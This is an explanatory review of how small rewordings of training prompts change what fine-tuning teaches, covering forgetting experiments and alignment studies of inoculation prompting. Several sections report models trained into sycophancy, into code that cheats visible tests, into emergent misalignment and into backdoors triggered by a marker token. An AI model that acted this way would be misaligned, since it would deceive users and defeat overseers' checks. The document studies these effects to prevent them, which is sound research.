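# How small paraphrases of training-time context change what fine-tuning teaches a model

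## What is training-time context, and what counts as a small paraphrase of it?

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples that demonstrate a task or style. Each example is usually surrounded by some fixed text: an instruction that describes the task, a system prompt (text a developer places before the conversation to set the model's role), or a sentence that frames the user's request. This surrounding text is the *training-time context*. The version used during fine-tuning is the *training prompt*, and the version used to test the fine-tuned model is the *evaluation prompt*.

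*Training Prompt Matters* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrasing the training prompt can change how much a model forgets of earlier tasks. Practitioners have mostly treated the prompt's wording as arbitrary, assuming that instructions with the same meaning teach the same thing. Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, have also found cases where a single word matters.

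### Inside one training example

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, on school arithmetic problems with answers in a foreign language. One of their examples, lightly shortened, has these parts:

| Part | Content | Does the loss count these tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "You always respond in German." | No |
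| User message | Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many is that in all? | No |
| Answer | Im April verkaufte Natalia 48 Clips, im Mai 48 ÷ 2 = 24. Zusammen sind das 72. | Yes, every one |

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the loss is the quantity that training pushes down. With *t* for the training prompt, *x* for the user message and *y* for the answer, it is

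loss = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | t, x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

which is large when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The system prompt and the question appear only to the right of the bar. Training never rewards the model for producing the sentence "You always respond in German."

The context still affects every prediction, so the same target text can produce different updates under different contexts. If the context tells the model to answer in German, the model already gives German words a high probability, so the loss starts low and training changes the weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) less. If the context is "You are a helpful assistant" instead, the same German answer is improbable, and training changes the weights more.

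A model always trains under some context, if only the default one. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, define a prefix as all the fixed tokens before the user's query. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, those tokens include a header with a date even when nobody has written a system prompt.

This procedure is *supervised fine-tuning*: people or another model supply finished answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Many of the experiments adjust only a small add-on, by a method called low-rank adaptation, or *LoRA*. It freezes an original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices U and V beside it, so that the layer computes with

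W + (α/r)·UV.

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales the addition. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. Shi and colleagues used rank 8 on two kinds of matrix in each attention layer and passed over the data ten times. Zhao and colleagues used rank 32 and a single pass, as did Tan and colleagues in their Qwen runs.

One of the thin matrices starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves just like the original. The other starts with random values. A *seed* is the number that fixes these and other random choices, including the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models, so a difference between two wordings has to be distinguishable from the variation between seeds. Tan and colleagues report results over three seeded runs. Shi and colleagues average two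 runs for their smaller models and have one for the larger.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The training prompt therefore also influences which answers are scored.

### Three phenomena from alignment research

*Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful or hostile behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, usually insecure code. In an experiment summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on answers that contained security holes, then examined the models' replies to general questions. One comparison set kept the insecure code but gave an educational reason for it, so research on emergent misalignment has involved training-time context from the beginning. Tan and colleagues measure the behaviour with eight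 open-ended questions and 100 replies to each. A second model grades every reply for alignment from 0 to 100, and a coherent reply that scores below 50 counts as misaligned.

*Inoculation prompting* deliberately uses training-time context. Suppose the training data consists of correct solutions written in Spanish and in capitals, but the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. Tan and colleagues add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait ("You always speak in Spanish"), train as usual, and remove the prompt at test time. They hope the model then learns the trait less as a default. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied the same technique at the same time in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, and credit the Tan group with the name. They put the request in the user's message because, in preliminary trials, putting it in the system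 prompt reduced the model's ability more. Both versions change each training pair (x, y) to (x′, y), leaving the answer as it was. The intervention is only a sentence or two of context, so it's a natural place to look for effects of wording.

*Subliminal learning* is the transfer of a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Tan and colleagues reproduced a subliminal learning experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt about loving owls and had it write lists of random numbers, about 30,000 examples in total. They then fine-tuned a model on the numbers, asked for its favourite animal in 50 different phrasings, and counted how often it named the owl. Researchers often take the precaution of varying the test question, but they usually phrase the training prompt only one way.

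### Rewording the test, rewording the training, changing the request

Rewording a prompt at test time does not change the model's weights. The same model may well answer two phrasings of a question differently, which is why prompt engineering exists.

Testing the effect of rewording the training context requires two models, trained on the same examples but with different phrasings of the context. The tester then evaluates both models with the same prompt, so any difference in their behaviour, apart from chance, must come from what training did to the weights.

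The meaning can change at either stage, and it is unsurprising when that matters. For example, a model trained to answer with faulty code practices following instructions if the prompts request faulty code, but learns something much worse if they request ordinary code.

A *paraphrase* is a rewording that a competent reader would take as the same request. A rewording that alters what the prompt asks for or permits is a *change of meaning*. This distinction can be hard to apply. The pairs below all come from published experiments and are ordered roughly from closest to furthest apart.

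| One wording | The other wording | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | "Respond as if the above solution is correct." | One verb |
| "You are malicious." | "You are evil." | One adjective, a near-synonym |
| "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review" | "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review" | Word order, and the loss of "concise" |
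| Four sentences: the model loves owls, thinks of them constantly, prefers them to all other animals and should let this colour its answers | "You really love owls." | The instruction about answers is gone |
| "the code you write often has a subtle error of some sort" | "You notice that users often ask you to write code." | The fault is gone: a changed request |

Even the two wordings in the top pair may differ slightly in meaning. Wichers and colleagues used them in a task where the user proposes an answer to a problem about greatest common divisors, and the model learns to agree and then work through the solution. To *respond* as if the user were right could mean only saying so, while to *behave* as if the user were right could cover the working as well. Most readers would overlook this distinction, so the pair counts as a paraphrase.

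"Malicious" and "evil" are a little further apart in meaning. Malice is a wish to do harm, whereas "evil" is a broader judgment of character that could also fit someone merely indifferent to suffering. Tan and colleagues call these prompts paraphrases. They also call the short owl prompt a paraphrase, which is harder to accept because only the long version tells the model to do something with its answers.

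The summary prompts come from Shi and colleagues, who generated 20 rewordings per task and describe them as matching the original in meaning and length. They see only minor lexical and syntactic differences in this pair, but the original asks for a concise summary and the rewording no longer asks for a short one. In another set, the original instruction for a reading task says to choose the more probable option if several seem plausible. Two of the rewordings drop this rule and are about half as long. For the training method they propose, Shi and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produce the candidates, allowing it to change length, structure and tone and telling it that "Creativity is encouraged". Some of the differences they found could therefore come from a slightly changed request, although these examples don't show that the missing words caused them. Ruling out this explanation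 would take pairs that match more closely in meaning.

The code prompts at the bottom of the table show why counting shared words isn't enough to identify a small paraphrase. Tan and colleagues wrote the second as a placebo for the first. Both full prompts open by saying that the model writes code for users, and both close with "Outside of code, you are a helpful, honest, and harmless assistant." They differ only in the middle, which contains the request. Measured by word overlap, they could easily seem more similar than the two summary prompts.

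A competent reader has to judge whether two prompts are equivalent, and competent readers will sometimes disagree. We could avoid relying on human judgement by calling two prompts equivalent when the model answers alike under both before fine-tuning. But that definition would exclude many of the interesting pairs, because how strongly a prompt already elicits a trait is one of the suspected causes of the difference after fine-tuning.

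### The train-by-test grid

Some notation helps to keep training and testing apart, and Zhao and colleagues supply it. Choose a *trait*, meaning a measurable behaviour that fine-tuning may teach. Let z(y) be 1 if an answer y shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Then

B(s; t) = E_x E_{y ∼ f_t(· | s, x)} [z(y)],

where f_t is the model fine-tuned under training prompt t, and the averages run over test questions x and over the answers the model gives to them under evaluation prompt s. In words, B(s; t) is the rate of the trait when a model trained under t is tested under s. For traits that come in degrees, z can be a score.

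The values of B form a grid, with a row for each training prompt and a column for each evaluation prompt. In the example below, the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters, and the trait of interest is the capital letters. Tan and colleagues used both Spanish prompts, with different models, and neither prompt mentions capital letters. The percentages are invented to show how to read the grid.

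| Trained under | Tested under "You always speak in Spanish" | Tested under "You always respond in Spanish" | Tested with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 97 | 96 | 55 |
| "You always respond in Spanish" | 96 | 97 | 80 |
| No system prompt | 98 | 98 | 97 |

The *wording effect* is the difference between two rows in the same column when their training prompts are paraphrases of each other. It equals B(s; t) − B(s; t′), with s held fixed. In the last column it is 55 − 80, or −25 points. In the first column it is one point, so a researcher who tested only under the "speak" prompt would conclude that the choice of verb made no difference.

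*Conditionalization* shows up along a row. The model in the top row writes in capitals 97 per cent of the time under its own training prompt and 55 per cent of the time without it, so it has learned the trait partly as something to do when that prompt is there. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, use the term for a learned trait that appears only when particular features of the context are present; in practice it is a matter of degree. Zhao and colleagues put a number on it, which they call narrowness:

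Δ(t) = B(t; t) − the average of B(s; t) over the other evaluation prompts.

The average excludes any prompt that asks for the trait outright, since a model may comply with such a request regardless of what it has learned. In the invented grid, narrowness is 97 − 75.5 = 21.5 points for the top row, 9 for the middle row, and −1 for the bottom row.

Comparisons along the diagonal need more care because B(t; t) and B(t′; t′) differ in both the training prompt and the evaluation prompt. Shi and colleagues make a diagonal comparison when they measure performance on the task a model was just trained on, since they test each model under its own training prompt. When they measure forgetting, they test every model on an earlier task under that task's original prompt, so they compare models within a column, with a task score in place of z.

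Published experiments fill in different amounts of the grid. In their main tests for emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues work in the column with no system prompt. Wichers and colleagues report individual cells, labelling each result with its training and evaluation prompts. Zhao and colleagues come closest to filling the grid. They fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of 15 system prompts, four traits and two models, and tested each under every prompt in the set. But their prompts include an angel, a merchant, an amnesiac and a string of random characters. Because these prompts differ in meaning, the gaps between their rows measure the effect of context in general and can't be attributed to wording.

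## Do paraphrased instructions change what ordinary task training teaches?

Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They taught models ordinary language tasks, such as summarising product reviews, and varied only the wording of the instruction. The wording barely affected scores on the task being taught, but it changed scores on other tasks a lot. There is fairly good evidence that some of the effect on other tasks is real, but the headline percentages probably make it look bigger than it is. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the variation in those scores comes from chance.

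### Twenty-one versions of one instruction

The experiment uses three tasks in a row. In one case, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews. They then fine-tuned the resulting model to summarise Amazon reviews. They ran this second step 21 times from the same starting point, once with the original human-written instruction and once with each of 20 paraphrases.

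Each of the 21 models then took three tests. The Yelp task measured forgetting, and a classification task that none of the models had trained on measured generalization. All models received the same instruction within each of these tests. In the third test, on Amazon summaries, each model received the instruction wording it had been trained with.

All the tasks come from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection from 2022 with instructions written by experts. Shi and colleagues used 26 of its datasets, which cover question answering, summarization, sentiment, title writing and several other skills, with about 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples each. Besides Llama-2, they tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The score is Rouge-L, which is based on the longest series of words that the model's answer and the reference answer share in the same order.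 For classification tasks, it amounts to accuracy.

Shi and colleagues report each score S relative to the model trained under the original instruction:

relative change = (S_paraphrase − S_original) / S_original × 100%.

On the Amazon summaries, the 21 models scored nearly the same. On the other two tasks they spread out widely. In the Llama-2 case, the best and worst wordings were 156 percentage points apart on the Yelp task and 110 points apart on the unseen task. These two wordings gave very different results:

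| Instruction while learning to summarise | Yelp task (forgetting) | Unseen task (generalization) |
|---|---|---|
| "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review" | −65% | −55% |
| "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review" | +91% | +52% |

Both sentences are paraphrases, since the original instruction is at zero by definition. The clumsier one did far better, so a developer who chose the tidier wording would have got a worse result. The word "concise", which appears only in the tidier one, may have contributed to the difference.

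Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in all three models, and also when all the tasks were classification or all were text generation.

### Are some wordings better overall?

A wording could help with one task and hurt with another. To check, Shi and colleagues combined each of 15 pairs of first and second tasks with eight unseen tasks, making 120 three-task sequences. They tested each pair's 21 models on the first task and the eight unseen ones. For every two of these nine tasks, they then calculated the correlation between the scores across the 21 models.

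Most of the correlations were positive, often reaching 0.6, and a few were slightly negative. The models that remembered the first task best also tended to do best on unseen tasks. Shi and colleagues conclude that some wordings are better overall. If each wording suited only some tasks, the correlations would scatter around zero.

A correlation of 0.6 means that two tasks' scores share about a third of their variation (0.6² = 0.36). With only 21 models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single correlation, although the correlations within a pair aren't independent because they all come from the same 21 models.

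The evidence is also narrower than the figure of 120 sequences suggests. The sequences come in groups of eight that share the same trained models and differ only in the final test. One of the 15 training pairs appears twice. Only nine datasets serve as the second task, the one with the reworded instruction, so the conclusions about wording rest on nine instructions. The instruction for the Amazon summaries is used in six of the 15 pairs.

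### How large is the effect in points?

Shi and colleagues plot the relative changes and not the underlying scores, so the gap in points between the two wordings in the table could be small or very large. Even a small gap looks dramatic in relative terms when the baseline is low. If the model trained under the original instruction scored 10 out of 100 on the Yelp task, the two wordings would score 3.5 and 19.1. If it scored 50, they would score 17.5 and 95.5. The baseline can't have been much above 52, because a 91% improvement would then take the score past 100.

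This also makes it harder to interpret the contrast between the trained task and the others. The same five-point difference is 10% of a score of 50 and 50% of a score of 10, so the percentages will be larger for a task the model has partly forgotten than for one it has just learned. This probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, because summaries also tend to get low Rouge-L scores. Llama-2 averaged only about 23 to 25 on a five-task sequence that included three summarization tasks.

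In a follow-up experiment, Shi and colleagues trained models on five tasks in sequence and chose each instruction by how well the model already predicted the answers under it. One condition used the most favourable paraphrase and another used the least favourable. The final average over all five tasks differed by 1.2 to 3.0 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model, the tasks and the training method. This difference is useful but far smaller than 156%. It probably understates the full effect of wording, since the average includes the task learned last, and the chosen paraphrases need not be the ones with the best and worst outcomes.

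The results also depend on the model. Llama-2 and Qwen3 are both small and dated by late 2026, and Llama-2 generally forgot more. On one sequence of generation tasks, each new task lowered scores on the earlier ones by an average of 5.6 points for Llama-2-7b-chat and 1.3 for Qwen3-8b. On a mixed sequence, the losses were 3.9 and 2.1 points. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) also found less forgetting in larger models after general instruction tuning, with an average of 8.5 on a 100-point scale for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 6.7 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Better wording can help less when a model forgets less, so the Llama-2 percentages are a poor guide to current models.

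"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a drop in performance doesn't necessarily mean a model has lost knowledge, and that a different prompt can sometimes restore the ability. Shi and colleagues tested the Yelp task with only one instruction. After ten passes over Amazon summaries, a model might still be able to judge sentiment but respond to a Yelp review with a short summary, which would score close to zero. In that case, the wording used in training would have changed how readily the old instruction elicits the old skill. That would still matter to users, but it would be easier to fix.

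### Wording or luck?

Shi and colleagues had only two seeded runs per wording for Llama-2-7b-chat. They saw nothing anomalous in the single runs of their larger models, but they don't report how much the scores vary when only the seed changes. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the 156 points is due to wording. They have released code for their method of choosing prompts, but its instructions don't describe any scripts for the 21-wording experiment, so an outsider would have to rebuild that experiment to find out.

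If only chance were at work, the best and worst of 21 normally distributed scores would differ by about 3.8 standard deviations on average. For chance alone to produce a typical gap of 156 points, the standard deviation would have to be about 41% of the baseline score even after averaging two runs, which is a lot of noise. For comparison, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how harmful a small Llama model's replies became after five fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random choices. In the most extreme case, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

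Still, a task with a low baseline could be much noisier than that, especially if some runs keep the habit of answering with a label and others lose it. The 156-point gap is also the most striking example from several models and task sequences, so it is probably inflated. And if the model trained under the original instruction did poorly by chance, every paraphrase would look better than it is.

Shi and colleagues take the positive correlations between tasks as a sign that the effects aren't random, but random differences between runs could also produce these correlations. Suppose all 21 models had trained under the same wording, and by chance some runs disturbed the original model more than others. The more disturbed models would do worse on both the Yelp task and the unseen tasks, so the correlations would still be positive. The correlations show that some models are better overall, which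 we would expect whether the cause is the wording or the seed.

Shi and colleagues provide better evidence by measuring prediction error before training on the second task, when the later run's seed could not affect it. Wordings with a lower initial error tended to give better scores on other tasks afterwards. In the follow-up experiment, choosing the favourable wordings raised the final average and choosing the unfavourable ones lowered it, in all eight combinations of model, tasks and method. Chance is unlikely to explain this, so the wording very probably has some effect, though its size is still unknown.

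### Does the trained task really stay the same?

The finding that wording hardly affects the trained task has a precedent. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tried more than 30 templates for a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models learned just as fast with many irrelevant or misleading templates as with good ones. If misleading instructions often don't slow learning, it's not surprising that paraphrases have little effect.

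But testing each model under its own training wording can miss differences. For example, Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether a product was relevant to a search query. Some models were trained with one instruction and others with a different instruction for the same task, using three seeds for each. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, counting whichever of the two labels the model assigns the higher probability as its answer.

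| Trained under | Tested under instruction 1 | Tested under instruction 10 | Average over ten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | 69.6 | 68.6 | 67.4 |
| Instruction 10 | 68.6 | 69.7 | 67.2 |

When both models are tested under the same instruction, their scores differ by about a point, and which model is ahead depends on the instruction. Testing each model only under its own wording would miss this, because those scores are 69.6 and 69.7. The evidence is modest, since the gap is small and changing the seed alone moved these scores by a few tenths of a point. Still, it shows how the near-identical summary scores in the experiment by Shi and colleagues could hide a difference.

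Choi's main experiment used a different search task, judging whether a passage answers a query. Choi trained models with either a short instruction or a more detailed one, then tested them all with the same ten new instructions. Models trained with the short instruction ranked passages slightly better on average at all three Qwen3 sizes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.524 against 0.502 at the smallest size, 0.724 against 0.710 at the middle size and 0.741 against 0.729 at the largest.

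Choi mainly wanted to know how much a trained model's score still varied with the test instruction. The table shows the standard deviation of the score across the ten test instructions, so a lower number means the score varied less.

| Model | Short training instruction | Detailed training instruction | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0265 | 0.0299 | 0.0034 (−0.0043 to 0.0115) |
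| Qwen3-4B | 0.0143 | 0.0152 | 0.0009 (−0.0030 to 0.0069) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0086 | 0.0189 | 0.0103 (0.0021 to 0.0173) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0059 | 0.0083 | 0.0024 (−0.0013 to 0.0086) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0165 | 0.0155 | −0.0009 (−0.0044 to 0.0027) |

Only Qwen3-8B showed a clear difference. The difference appeared with all three seeds, and a third training instruction gave nearly the same result as the detailed one. When the test instruction was the bare question of whether the passage answers the query, the Qwen3-8B models scored 0.727 and 0.690. Under another test instruction, they scored 0.744 and 0.746.

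This experiment accounts for chance more carefully than Shi and colleagues' did, but it is a less clean test of paraphrase because the detailed instruction also sets a stricter standard. It tells the model to accept a passage only if it "directly and substantially" answers the query. Choi acknowledges that the instructions differ in both length and explicitness, and doesn't attribute the result to either. The experiment didn't look at unrelated tasks, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding about forgetting.

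Larger changes to the prompt can affect how well a model learns the trained task. *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* describes an attempt to teach chess to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning worked much better when the game so far appeared as one block of standard chess notation than when the moves alternated between user and assistant messages. Both formats contain the same moves, but changing the layout this way goes well beyond paraphrasing.

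### Many templates instead of one

Researchers had varied training instructions for years to make models better at following new ones before anyone compared individual wordings in this way. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) introduced FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model trained on many tasks phrased as natural-language instructions, with up to ten templates per task. The model did substantially worse on unseen tasks when the researchers removed the instructions from training and left only the inputs and outputs. It also did worse when they replaced the instruction with the name of the task and dataset. This showed that training context matters, although removing an instruction is a far bigger change than rewording it.

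*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) looked more closely at the number of templates. For a model called T0, 36 contributors helped build a collection of 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. Training with one randomly chosen template per dataset improved performance on many unseen tasks. Raising the average to 5.7 templates improved the median score on 8 of 11 test datasets and narrowed the spread of scores between test wordings on 7 of them. Adding templates that changed the task, such as asking for a question to fit a given answer, improved results further on most of the datasets.

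The FLAN researchers, however, had found that using more templates made a negligible difference. The T0 team suggested that their own templates were more varied in length and style, but did not test this. Neither project compared individual wordings with each other. Shi and colleagues did so five years later. If some wordings are better than others, using many might help partly because the model doesn't depend on a bad one. These older experiments can't separate that effect from the benefit of variety itself.

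*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on OpenVLA, a model that turns written instructions into robot movements. The researchers trained one copy on 210 phrasings of ten tasks and another on only the original instructions, using the same demonstrations and number of training steps. The original model's success rate fell by 28 points when the test used unfamiliar phrasings. Extra training on the original wording did not remove this drop, but training on varied wordings did. The wording of the training instructions therefore made a large difference to what this model learned.

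Training on one wording doesn't always cause such problems. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes 12 models that learned from a single prompt template to generate random numbers following a requested probability distribution. The researchers then reworded the test prompt, for instance by adding an irrelevant remark about the weather or putting the same parameters in a structured data format. Every model did better on its worst wording after fine-tuning than on its best wording before, and fine-tuning made the models less sensitive to wording. The smallest Qwen models still had some trouble with the structured format. The experiment shows that a skill learned under one wording can carry over to others, but because all the models were trained on the same template, it doesn't show whether a different template would have taught them something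 else.

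## How much can a few words change an alignment technique?

In inoculation prompting, unlike ordinary task training, rewording the added sentence changes the technique itself. In a few experiments, swapping one word made the technique much less effective. Other changes that look just as small made little difference, and several of the largest differences in results were between prompts with different instructions.

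### "Behave" and "respond"

The closest pair comes from the greatest common divisor experiment, which concerns *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B Instruct, a small chat model from Google, on 1,000 examples. In every example, the user proposes a correct answer and the model congratulates them, so the model practices agreeing as well as arithmetic.

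Wichers and colleagues tested the model without the inoculation prompt and counted how often it confirmed a wrong answer. They averaged each result over at least five training runs with different seeds.

Training with the added sentence "Behave as if the above solution is correct." made the model less sycophantic than training without it. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the method much less effective. Wichers and colleagues show the results on a chart and describe the loss of effectiveness only as "large". They take it as a sign that the method can be brittle.

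They tried 16 inoculation prompts in total, and the others help to interpret this pair.

| What the prompt does | Example | Effect on agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| States that the user is right | "Note: The above solution is correct in this case." | Most reduced it |
| Tells the model to act as if the user is right | "Act as if the above solution is correct." | Most reduced it |
| Tells the model to say that the user is right | "Special instruction: Say the user is correct." | Worked poorly |
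| Asks for praise | "Give a response praising the user." | Most left it unchanged or increased it |

"Respond" failed along with "say", which would make sense if the model took "respond" to mean only saying that the user is right. The praise prompts fit this explanation. All of them made the model praise mistaken users less, but it still agreed with those users, so training seems to have suppressed little beyond what the prompt asked for. However, this doesn't fully explain why "say" failed. The model confirms a wrong answer by saying it is right, so an instruction to say that the user is correct should match the unwanted habit very closely.

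The difference between the pair may also be exaggerated, because Wichers and colleagues picked the pair out after seeing the results. Nine of the 16 prompts concern whether the user is right, which gave them 36 possible pairs to choose from. Still, with five runs per wording, a large gap is unlikely to be pure chance. Some equally small changes had no such effect. When they put "Special instruction:" in front of the "behave" sentence, the result was similar enough that they left it off their main chart.

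Still, the choice of verb mattered more than some quite different interventions. Wichers and colleagues also trained a model normally and warned it at test time that the user might be wrong, but the best of seven such warnings reduced sycophancy only slightly.

### Cheating code, biased reviews and insults

Wichers and colleagues ran three more experiments of this kind. In one, they trained Qwen2-7B on programming problems whose solutions cheat by returning exactly the value that the visible test expects. They used the base version of the model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. They tried four inoculation prompts, with five runs each. Only two of the four prompts left the model writing more correct programs than it did before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

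The best and worst of these prompts make nearly the same request. One asks for a solution that passes the given test "but will fail when given most other inputs" and should "not generalize". The other says that the code "should only work on the provided test case" and must "fail on all other inputs". A developer would have little reason to prefer one over the other. Both worked better than training normally and asking for a general solution at test time. The choice of prompt mattered less when half of the training solutions were honest, since every inoculation prompt then left the model better than it started.

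The experiment on reviews used Llama 3 8B Instruct and at least ten runs per prompt. The model had to predict the sentiment of restaurant reviews on a scale from 0 to 4. Wichers and colleagues selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. They reversed this pattern in the test data, so a model that had learned the shortcut would do badly. They tried six inoculation prompts, including these:

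| Wording | How it did |
|---|---|
| "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." | Best of the six |
| "Reviews about ambiance have higher sentiment than other reviews." | Less well than wordings that mention the category |
| "Give reviews with the ambiance category a higher sentiment than other reviews." | Worst of the six |

The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. It differs from the worst by only one verb and an article, but one sentence describes the data and the other tells the model what to do. The prompt in the middle row is closer in meaning to the best one. Each review came with tags naming its categories, so "the ambiance category" refers directly to a tag, while the model has to infer that link from "about ambiance".

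The best and worst inoculation prompts are probably less than 20 percentage points apart in average accuracy. Wichers and colleagues plot all nine training instructions they tried on a scale marked from 0.50 to 0.70. Those nine include useless instructions about food or shoe sizes, which did much worse than the accurate ones.

The experiment on insults used Qwen2-7B, trained on 24,000 Reddit replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic, again with five runs. OpenAI's automatic moderation service scored the model's replies for harassment from 0 to 1. Strongly worded prompts, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post:", protected the model better than the milder "Write a harassing response to this post:". Another prompt, which asked for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API", was ineffective. This is odd, because a moderation API produced the harassment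 score, so the prompt describes the measured trait almost literally. A base model may not connect that phrase with rude writing.

The differences in this experiment were small in absolute terms. The scores for all nine training instructions fit within a range of about 0.03 points, although the training replies averaged 0.36.

### "Malicious" and "evil"

Tan and colleagues found that a single adjective made a difference in a larger model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with one of four short system prompts, then tested it for emergent misalignment with no system prompt.

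| Training prompt | Misaligned answers at test time |
|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | Near zero |
| "You are malicious." | Near zero |
| "You are an evil assistant." | Reduced, but not to near zero |
| "You are evil." | Reduced much less |

It isn't clear how big the difference is. Tan and colleagues call the prompts that mention only evil "somewhat less effective" in the body of their paper, but they write in the appendix that "You are evil" has "much less effect". They give the rates only as bars on a chart.

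They trained three models per prompt, and their 95% error bars are less reliable than that label suggests. Their published code resamples the results many times and cuts off 2.5% at each end. If it resamples the averages of the three runs, as their description implies, the chance that a resample contains the lowest average three times is (1/3)³, or 3.7%. That is more than 2.5%, so the interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. When results scatter symmetrically, the true average lies inside such an interval only about 75% of the time.

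With only three runs per word, the difference could also be luck. If "malicious" and "evil" were equivalent, all three runs with one given word would still show less misalignment than all three with the other in one experiment out of 20. The evidence for "malicious" is somewhat stronger, because two different prompts containing it brought the rate close to zero, across six runs in total. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained eight more GPT-4.1 models with the full "malicious, evil" prompt and confirmed that it suppresses misalignment in standard tests. They did not train any with "evil" alone, so the evidence on that word alone still comes from the original runs.

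In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, results varied widely between runs that used the same wording. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocent-looking personal questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. A special format marked the 90 questions. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a test question used that format. They then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Four of these models never claimed to be Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of replies, but in one the prompt did not suppress the persona at all. A different prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known person of the 20th century might have given, suppressed the persona in every run.

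These two prompts make different requests, so they aren't paraphrases. But they show that wording may affect a technique's reliability as well as its average performance. A study with three runs per prompt has a 73% chance (0.9³) of missing a failure that happens one time in ten.

### Similar sentences with different content

The prompts with "malicious" never mention code, yet they work as well as the prompt about a subtle error, which describes the fault in the data. Tan and colleagues compared this more specific prompt with its similar-looking placebo, again using GPT-4.1, insecure code and three runs. The specific prompt prevented most emergent misalignment, but the placebo and a string of meaningless symbols did not.

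All of these system prompts were removed at test time. If removing a prompt were enough to keep misalignment from appearing, the placebo should have helped too. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the content of the prompt matters, but it doesn't test the effect of paraphrasing, because the two prompts differ in meaning.

A prompt that works on one dataset may fail on another. Tan and colleagues built a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, by mixing 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained a special marker with 6,000 examples of secure code that did not. "You are a malicious, evil assistant." was a poor inoculation prompt here. It worked once they added that the model is malicious "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt" and otherwise helpful. The longer prompt describes when the bad behaviour occurs, though it doesn't name the marker. The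 ranking of prompts therefore depends on the behaviour that the data train into the model.

This is a practical problem for developers who know only roughly what they want to prevent. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* concludes that, for them, inoculation may be no better than other changes to the training signal.

### Loving owls, hating owls and loving birds

In the insecure-code experiments, a prompt had to describe the unwanted behaviour. The subliminal learning experiment gave a stranger result. Before training, GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time. After fine-tuning on number lists from an owl-loving model, it did so 25% of the time. Tan and colleagues repeated the training with four different system prompts:

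| Training prompt | Did it prevent the learned preference for owls? |
|---|---|
| Four sentences about loving owls, ending with an instruction to let this colour the answers | Yes |
| "You really love owls." | Yes |
| Three sentences that begin "You hate owls." | Yes |
| Four sentences that begin "You love birds." | No |

The short owl prompt still worked, so in this case a fairly loose paraphrase didn't stop the technique from working. Reversing the prompt's meaning didn't stop it either. But replacing "owls" with "birds" removed the protection, even though this kept the affection and only made the animal more general.

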